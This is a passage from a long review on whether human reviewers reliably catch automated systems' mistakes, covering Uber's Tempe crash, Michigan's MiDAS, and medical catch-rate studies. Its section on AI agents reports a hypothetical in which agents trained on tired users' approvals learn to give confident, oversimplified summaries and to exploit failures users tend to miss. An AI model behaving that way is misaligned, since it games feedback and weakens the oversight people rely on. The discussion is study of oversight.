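A crash in Arizona supports the fourth view better, because investigators could establish which other protections Uber had given up while it relied on a driver. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Software was driving the modified Volvo, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it.

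The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the source of the times below.

| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
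| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and finally "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
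| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The driver did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also didn't include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible intentions, although Uber trained its drivers for that situation.

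Uber deliberately included the one-second delay to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms, and it expected the driver to deal with real emergencies. But the car gave her no alert when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, the car was not designed to brake hard to lessen the impact. The alarm came a fifth of a second before the car hit the woman, too late for any driver to react.

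Uber had also given up the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies feared that the two sets of radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system switched on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car missed the woman in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

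Until autumn 2017, Uber also put a second employee in each car to record events. It then installed a tablet that simplified the recording, and reduced the crew to one person per car, which let it test more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the footage.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the software. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system because it rarely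 fails.

The backstop could have worked that night, and a defender of human oversight can fairly say that this driver did not do her job. But the changes Uber made afterwards suggest how much it had relied on her. Within nine months, Uber had put a second employee back in each car, stopped the software from discarding an object's past movements, removed the braking delay and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. In Uber's simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

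The NTSB does not say that Uber left these protections out because it had a driver, and Uber had technical reasons for some of its choices. Still, the driver's presence made the test seem acceptable, since it is hard to believe that Uber would have sent the car out with a built-in delay before emergency braking and nobody at the wheel.

### Who takes the blame

Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable for the crash. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the people responsible for it.

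The Tempe driver fits this description only in part. She could have watched the road, but she had no control over the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the empty passenger seat. Blaming her alone would have been unfair and dangerous, because a company that only replaces a careless driver leaves the next driver in the same position.

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, finds a similar pattern in public policy. He examined 41 documents, mostly laws and bills, that set out how officials should oversee algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official be able to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green claims that people can't reliably provide the protection these policies expect. Whether that is true depends on measurements of how often people catch errors. He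 also claims that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials who believe that a person will correct the errors worry less about adopting an algorithm that makes them.

Green argues that human oversight also lets an agency promote an algorithm while shifting responsibility for its flaws to staff. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics raised its limitations, the agency called it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. Detroit police arrested a man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed," and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had far more influence than the detective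 over whether the city used it.

Green gives the example of *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score at sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, since the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they may not change any. Because judges kept their discretion, the court could approve the tool without deciding whether it was accurate enough to affect how long someone spends in prison.

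The claim about legitimacy is harder to prove than the claim about ability. Green shows that officials cite human oversight when they defend algorithms, but he doesn't show how many they would have rejected without it. *Loomis* is an unusually clear case because the court made judicial discretion a condition of its approval.

Green also argues that even perfect oversight would legitimise systems that are unjust no matter how accurate they are, such as police facial recognition. This argument is a reason to ban certain systems, but it isn't evidence that a reviewer makes a system more likely to fail.

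### Caseworkers and AI agents

A Dutch city recently gave this kind of reassurance about Avola, a program that turns welfare law into rules and advises caseworkers on who qualifies for benefits. The city stresses in its public register of algorithms that the caseworker makes the final decision. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined this safeguard with eight people from the city, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups, using a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's work.

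In the failure they describe, Avola could receive out-of-date records and wrongly find an applicant ineligible. The caseworker thinks Avola simply applies the law, so doesn't suspect a mistake, and the applicant loses benefits they are entitled to. One participant suggested that caseworkers might also be short of time and have to justify any disagreement with Avola in writing to colleagues who check whether it was warranted, which would make agreeing much easier than disagreeing.

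This scenario is hypothetical. No caseworkers took part in the study, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights. They did find a gap in the city's assessment of the program. When asked how it measured Avola's errors, the city said they happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without counting the errors, the city can't know what share of them its caseworkers catch, so it has no basis for telling the public that caseworkers are a safeguard.

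AI agents give the reviewer more to do. An agent carries out many steps for its user, such as editing files or making payments, and asks for approval along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user has to get the task done and also judge whether each step is safe. Agents produce plans, explanations and intermediate results faster than anyone can properly review them, and people who are repeatedly asked for approval stop reading the requests closely. Mitchell and colleagues add that heavy use of AI weakens the skills and critical thinking an overseer needs.

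They also describe a danger that Bainbridge's operators did not face. Unlike the controller in a process plant, an AI agent might get worse because its user has stopped paying attention. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and often judge agents partly by how users respond to them. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training may reward confident, oversimplified summaries, which make the next review weaker. An agent might also learn which of its failures users tend to miss. A reviewer who misses most errors can therefore do net harm even if this feedback makes the agent only moderately worse.

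Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but report no new experiment showing that it happens. The loop depends on developers treating approval as proof of good work. Developers could break it by checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives its user results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and its user has to keep track of a long plan as it unfolds. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Others object that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no one has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that laws and safety frameworks call for oversight now.

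### What happened when Michigan removed the reviewer

Removing people from an automated system can also cause serious harm. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud by benefit claimants. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without human involvement. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

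The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period and published the error rates.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Error rate | Wrong findings (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The staff may not account for the whole difference in error rates, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and the evidence may have been stronger from the start in the cases they handled. If human involvement had cut the error rate of the fully automated findings to 44%, the agency would have made about 16,500 fewer false findings of fraud, but about 27,600 of the 62,784 findings would still have been wrong.

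Missing review therefore accounts for at most about 37% of the errors. The larger fault was probably the rule, which treated a mismatch in the records and an unanswered message as proof of intent to cheat. A clerk who applied that rule faithfully would have made the same mistakes as the computer. In that sense automation was not the root of the problem, although it let the agency apply a bad rule to tens of thousands of people very quickly.

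The weak appeal process helps explain why the errors went on for nearly two years. Many people couldn't contest the findings against them earlier because they first learned of them when the state took their money. An appeal can't prevent a false accusation, but if the notices had reached people, many successful appeals would probably have exposed the problem much sooner.

Michigan's experience is a good reason not to abolish weak human oversight, and the main critics of human oversight do not propose abolishing it. Green says that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". He wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it, and to produce evidence that any human review they plan works. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to give overseers much better support. The figures from Michigan support Green's demand for evidence over a rule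 that only requires a person to be involved. If staff had taken part in every case and done no better than they did in the cases they handled, more than four in ten fraud findings would still have been false.

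## How often people catch a machine's mistakes

The catch rate is the share of a machine's mistakes that the people checking it detect and correct. Engineers need it to test their common assumption that an operator fails to answer one alarm in ten, and agencies need it to show that human review works, which Green wants them to do before they rely on it. Researchers have measured the catch rate, or something close to it, mainly in medicine. The results range from about 20% to 75%, all below the 90% that the engineers' assumption implies.

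Automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues saw in the Patriot shootdowns, takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a doctor orders a biopsy because software has flagged healthy tissue. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour the software did not mark. A reviewer who has no evidence that the machine is wrong will let the same errors through, but that isn't bias, and taking more care wouldn't help.

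### A child-welfare hotline with a faulty score

The field case most favourable to people comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody phones the county's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation, or "screen it in". In August 2016 the county gave its workers a tool that condensed hundreds of items of government data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

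The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 referrals and exclude calls that the county had to investigate regardless of the worker's judgment.

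Workers coped well with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. After visiting the families, social workers opened a welfare case for more than half of the underestimated group but only 15% of the rest. For cases that a correct score would have labelled mandatory, the screen-in rate was roughly the same whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. In reliability analysis terms, the workers' dependence on the tool was close to zero for these cases.

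Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels, but also somewhat under 34% of the correct ones. Random overrides would have produced the same rate for both, so the workers could tell wrong labels from correct ones only slightly better than chance. Lower on the scale, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones.

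A worker may have been right to override a correct label, because the score covers only part of what a worker has to consider. The "correct" score is also only the tool's estimate from the right inputs, and many of the miscalculations were small.

Workers escaped the tool's errors partly by ignoring the tool. Before it arrived, they screened in 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, so much of what looks like catching errors was workers deciding as they always had. But that figure rose to 71% afterwards, while the overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%, so the scores did change which families the county investigated.

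De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers caught the mistakes mainly because they could still listen to the caller and check the original records, and because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The records still showed the correct family history, which the tool had read as zero. Showing workers only a score may also have helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the glitch, but it might also have persuaded workers to stop checking the records. The study was retrospective, so the researchers couldn't test these explanations. The workers apparently corrected individual cases without realising that the tool itself was faulty.

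### Doctors with wrong advice

Radiologists did much worse in a 2023 experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

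| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a catch rate, because a radiologist who rates a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion has caught the error. Radiologists who rejected the suggestion but picked another wrong category count as failures.

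These figures should not be applied directly to hospitals. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than advice with no advice, so some of the gap may come from the images themselves.

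In other experiments, people caught more mistakes, but the rates were still low for a safeguard. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own, they followed the wrong ratings 36.1% of the time. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a similar result from 2004, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

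*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites research on clinicians who checked a computer's readings of electrocardiograms. The clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, so they presumably caught about three-quarters. Even so, 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may be harder to doubt than a number. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the model's ordinary advice,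 and the other half were offered advice in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

The physicians offered flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment. They named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the other group. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If it did no harm in the other three, the 14-point average implies a loss of about 28 points in the cases with errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so those who read the wrong advice may have lost more than 28 points.

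The trial is weaker evidence about training because, as Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. The course may have helped a good deal and still left them vulnerable.

### A machine that stops working

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, tested whether doctors would notice a machine breaking down. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

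The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% in the last block, where the AI was always wrong. Each correct answer in that block meant that a physician had rejected the AI's advice, so the physicians caught about 58% of its errors. That is a higher rate than any group reached in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But a physician who realized that the AI was always wrong could have ignored it completely, and few seem to have done so. Only six physicians (12.5%) said without being asked that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

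The trial also tested a popular remedy by having one group of physicians form a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, so that it could not influence their first impression. This did not improve their performance. In the last block they got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. The trial had only 48 participants, so the gap may not mean that the remedy does harm, but it is not evidence that the remedy works.

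The Milan study supports the same conclusion. Radiologists who made their own rating first and then saw a wrong one from the AI changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% of cases, hardly better than the 36.1% for those who saw the AI's rating first. A first judgement only helps if the person is willing to stand by it, and on this evidence it offers little protection. Pesapane nonetheless advises trainees to read the image before opening the AI's output, and in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* calls this the easiest protection available.

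The heart-sound trial was a laboratory test of one diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail as abruptly as the one in the trial. The researchers call their results initial evidence. Neely argues that a credit officer or junior lawyer who approves an AI agent's work fifty times a day is unlikely to do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it.

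### Cancers the software does not mark

Errors of omission are harder to study because the machine gives the reviewer nothing to disagree with. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the readers interpreted the same images with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas, while cameras tracked their eyes.

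AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on results published in *Radiology* in July 2026. The AI tool failed to mark the cancer in 14 cases. Readers had found a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone, but found only 39% with the AI. They also looked at these images slightly less thoroughly with the AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

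This is one of the few experiments that allow a rough estimate of the dependence, *d*, between a machine and its reviewer. The readers missed 29% of these cancers working alone (*N* = 0.29) and 61% with the AI. Setting Swain and Guttmann's *d* + (1 − *d*)*N* equal to 0.61 gives a *d* of about 0.45, just under the 0.5 they call high. The estimate is rough because it relies on medians from ten readers and on a test set that the researchers deliberately filled with AI errors. It also leaves out any tendency for the AI to miss the same cancers that people find difficult.

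The readers did better when the tool marked healthy tissue. They correctly cleared 21% of these cases alone and 39% with the AI. The tool attaches a suspicion score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, where the marks were scored at 35% and 10%, the number of readers who wrongly flagged something fell from six to two with the AI.

In Allegheny County the reverse was true, and workers corrected low scores more successfully than high ones. This was probably because a call to the hotline had already drawn attention to the child, so a worker who heard an alarming story could compare it with a reassuring score. A radiologist gets no such call about a small tumour in the corner of an image. Whether errors of omission are more dangerous probably depends on whether the reviewer has another reason to look.

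### The results side by side

| Source | Machine's mistake | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warning* | False diagnosis of atrial fibrillation | About 75% |
| AuntMinnieEurope | Mammogram rating wrong by one category | About 64% |
| *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* | Wrong advice on mammograms | 52% to 67% |
| Neely | Heart-sound AI that was always wrong | About 58% |
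| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers | Wrong mammogram rating | 45.5% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | False "mandatory" label | 43% |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancer not marked | 39% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | Wrong mammogram rating | 19.8% |

The rows are only loosely comparable, because some studies required people only to reject the machine's output, while others required them to give the right answer. They still help test the argument that a human backstop may do net harm. If reviewers catch 39% of errors, relying on them does more harm than good once that reliance makes the machine's errors 64% more frequent. If they catch 19.8%, an increase of about 25% is enough.

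### Rejecting a machine that is right

A reviewer's catch rate means little without the share of correct outputs the reviewer also rejects, since even a clumsy operator who blocks commands at random will stop some bad ones.

The ScreenTrustCAD trial, described in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, tested an AI tool on nearly 55,000 women undergoing breast screening in Sweden between April 2021 and June 2022. The AI read each mammogram independently alongside two radiologists. DOTmed, a medical equipment trade site, reports that clinicians recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. The radiologists seem to have been too sceptical of the AI, which researchers call algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

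According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies that look for algorithm aversion find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Experienced doctors catch more errors, but some of them may do so simply because they distrust the machine in general. In the mammogram experiment, though, the very experienced radiologists were also the most accurate, by a small margin, when the suggestion was right, so they were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

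Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little.

Patients may also be no worse off with a machine even when people catch few of its mistakes. In the MASAI trial, also in Sweden, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method of two readers. Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The radiologists may well have missed many of the AI's mistakes, but the AI found enough additional cancers to make up for it. This result justifies using the AI, but it is weak evidence that radiologists reliably catch its mistakes.

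### What separates high catch rates from low ones

The call workers in Allegheny County had information that did not come through the tool. A radiologist reviewing AI advice sees the same image the software analysed and can add only a different judgement of it. That judgement can be valuable, but it is easier for a person to abandon than a fact. A worker who reads in the file that a family has been investigated four times can rely on that fact even if the tool's output seems to conflict with it.

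The effort that checking takes also matters. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped in mammography and colonoscopy because the software points to a particular spot, which the doctor can quickly look at again. Checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, so the doctor saves little effort by checking and may not bother. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis. It fits most of the results, but the mammogram experiments show that people can follow bad advice even when the image is in front of them.

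Prior skill helps people catch a machine's mistakes, though how much it helps varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each group had just 30 readings, so the AI may have had some effect on very experienced readers, but it was clearly smaller than the effect on inexperienced ones.

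To catch a machine's mistake, a person needs skill relevant to that mistake. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment in which an AI wrongly classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. Doctors trusted the classifications despite evidence against them, and were no better than lay people at spotting the mistakes. The treatment was fictitious, so their medical knowledge probably didn't help much. The 20-hour course in Pakistan suggests that knowing about AI doesn't replace the relevant skill either. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, had practiced making the decision itself without the tool, which newer workers may never get to do.

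Time probably matters too, but there is less evidence for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that the call workers had time to inspect the records, and cite research in which time pressure increased reliance on decision aids. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises a warning from a scholar named Price that "rushed" health care, especially in poorly funded settings, limits clinicians' ability to oversee AI. None of the experiments with doctors compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones. Wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan, who had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case.

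Reviewers can't see some errors, however much time they have. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how a model performs across a whole population. A doctor may dismiss nine false alerts in a row without learning anything about the patients who triggered no alert. To find such failures, a hospital has to compare the model's output with what later happened to its patients.

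### What a decisive field study would measure

Most of these experiments presented too many machine errors, used too few reviewers and had no real consequences. The Allegheny study had real consequences but did not independently establish the right answers. A better study would follow a working system through its ordinary caseload and independently establish the right answer for each case, for example by waiting to see which patients developed cancer. It would have to include cases where the machine and the reviewer agreed, since both may be wrong.

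For a random share of cases, the reviewer would decide without seeing the machine's output. Comparing the two groups of cases would show how much the machine's mistakes lead reviewers into error, a dependence that engineers now have to guess. The researchers would also record how often reviewers overrode correct outputs, how long they spent on each case, how experienced they were, and whether each error was one of omission or commission. Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line each time they overrule the AI or it overrules them. A hospital that did this would already have some of the data.

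Measuring how often people catch a machine's mistakes takes a large study when the mistakes are rare. Suppose the true catch rate is about 50% and researchers want to estimate it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. They need about 384 machine errors (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05²), and more if a few reviewers handle most of them. If one output in 100 is wrong, researchers have to establish the correct answer in about 38,400 cases to find that many errors. MASAI, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, shows that a study of this size is possible. If one output in 10,000 is wrong, they have to check about 3.84 million cases.

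Neely proposes a cheaper method, planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. But this makes errors more common than usual, and people may watch more closely when they expect to find some. Planting errors is also ethically acceptable only if somebody can withdraw every one the reviewer misses before anyone acts on it. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised field trial of wrong scores in child-abuse cases would be unethical, and they could study the question only because the county had already made the mistake and was open about it.

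## Whether people can still catch failures as automation improves

The experiments on catch rates used machines that were often wrong, in some cases by design. As a machine improves, its reviewer prevents fewer harms because there are fewer to prevent. This is a concern only if the catch rate also falls, because an organisation relying on the old rate would then have less protection than it thinks. The rate could fall because mistakes become rare, reviewers get out of practice, or there is too much to check in the time available. The machine may also eventually become better than its reviewer at the judgement under review.

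### Rare mistakes

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for targets. They missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when 1% of the images did.

Suppose a reviewer misses a larger share of a machine's errors when those errors are rarer. If the machine is wrong half the time and the reviewer misses 7% of its errors, 3.5% of its outputs are uncaught errors (0.5 × 0.07). If engineers then cut the machine's error rate to 1% and the reviewer misses 30% of the errors, 0.3% of its outputs are uncaught errors. The machine's error rate has fallen by a factor of 50, but the rate of uncaught errors has fallen by a factor of only about 12.

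Improved automated systems are still safer than before. Uncaught errors would increase only if the miss rate rose by a larger factor than the error rate fell, and the miss rate can't exceed 100%. If reviewers now miss 30% of errors, any machine that makes less than 30% as many errors as the old one will reduce the uncaught total, even if reviewers stop catching anything. But a company that plans around the old miss rate would expect 0.07% of outputs to be uncaught errors, when the true figure would be more than four times that.

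The effect may be much stronger for very rare mistakes. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If a reviewer's catch rate fell that far as a machine's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, uncaught errors would drop only from 0.08% to 0.073% of outputs. That is an extreme extrapolation, partly because the game's figures are for individual kinds of item. But the figures suggest that a reviewer who corrects routine slips every day may overlook a kind of error that comes up once a year.

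There is some evidence from real work that people miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a study in which a hospital's breast screening service slipped 100 test mammograms into its normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. Half the test cases showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The radiologists knew that the second session was a study, so rarity wasn't the only difference, but one would expect them to take more care over what they believed were real patients.

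Searching an image is a different task from overseeing a machine. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was present, although they could distinguish targets from other items about as well as before. The shift was larger when the experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. Reviewers of automated decisions rarely get such prompt feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. Few studies tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses, possibly because its task was easy.

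*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* tested oversight more directly by varying the reliability of an automated adviser. Reliability had no clear overall effect on how often people rejected bad advice. People rejected slightly less of it from the more reliable adviser, but only when the adviser gave them the most information about its reasoning. People therefore probably catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rare, but the jump from 7% to 30% is a poor guide to how much smaller.

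### Mistakes that are harder to see

A better system may also make more convincing mistakes. Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if it is above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes most false matches, and those that remain are pairs of strangers whose photographs get very high similarity scores.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can catch false matches made by face recognition software in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*. They took pairs of photographs from four commercial programs and showed 12 pairs to each of 801 untrained volunteers, without telling them what the software had decided. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest settings and 21% of those from the strictest. The rarity of false matches can't explain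 the difference, because every volunteer saw nine false matches and three genuine ones.

The strictest settings produce about a hundredth as many false matches as the loosest, but reviewers would miss a larger share of them, so the number that get past both software and reviewer would fall only about 40-fold. The researchers chose the most similar pairs at each setting, so volunteers would probably do better on typical pairs. They might do worse with the poorer photographs that are common in practice, or if they knew that the software had declared a match.

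At the strictest settings, reviewers also accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some programs as from others, although the programs were about equally accurate. An agency that compares programs only on their own accuracy could therefore buy the one whose mistakes its staff are least able to catch.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge expected plant operators to lose the skills they would need when automation failed. The most discussed recent evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

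*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. The study compared 1,443 patients' colonoscopies, all done without AI, at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to the medical news publisher HMP Global Learning Network, so the true effect could be small or very large. The Hospitalist reports that every doctor in the study had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

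The study was observational, so other changes at the centres over those months, such as in the doctors' workload, could have contributed. The analysis adjusted for the patients' age and sex, both of which strongly affect how many adenomas doctors find, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point one out. Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that the drop indicated "a genuine change in behavior". Patients are no better off either way, but a habit should be quicker to correct than a lost skill.

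Practicing without automation is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. The Allegheny call workers had learned to make decisions before their tool existed, and very experienced readers of brain scans seemed unaffected by the AI's false marks. These cases suggest that skill protects people once they have it, but they don't show how much practice people need to keep it. The Polish doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI, but their detection rate in those procedures fell, so occasional unaided work was apparently not enough.

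AI tools can still be worth using in a hospital even if doctors lose some skill. If the AI is unavailable for one colonoscopy in ten, a gain of 0.7 points in the other nine is enough to offset a six-point loss in that one. The loss matters more if a failure makes the AI unavailable to everyone at once, or if the hospital relies on its doctors to notice what the AI misses.

### More approvals than people can read

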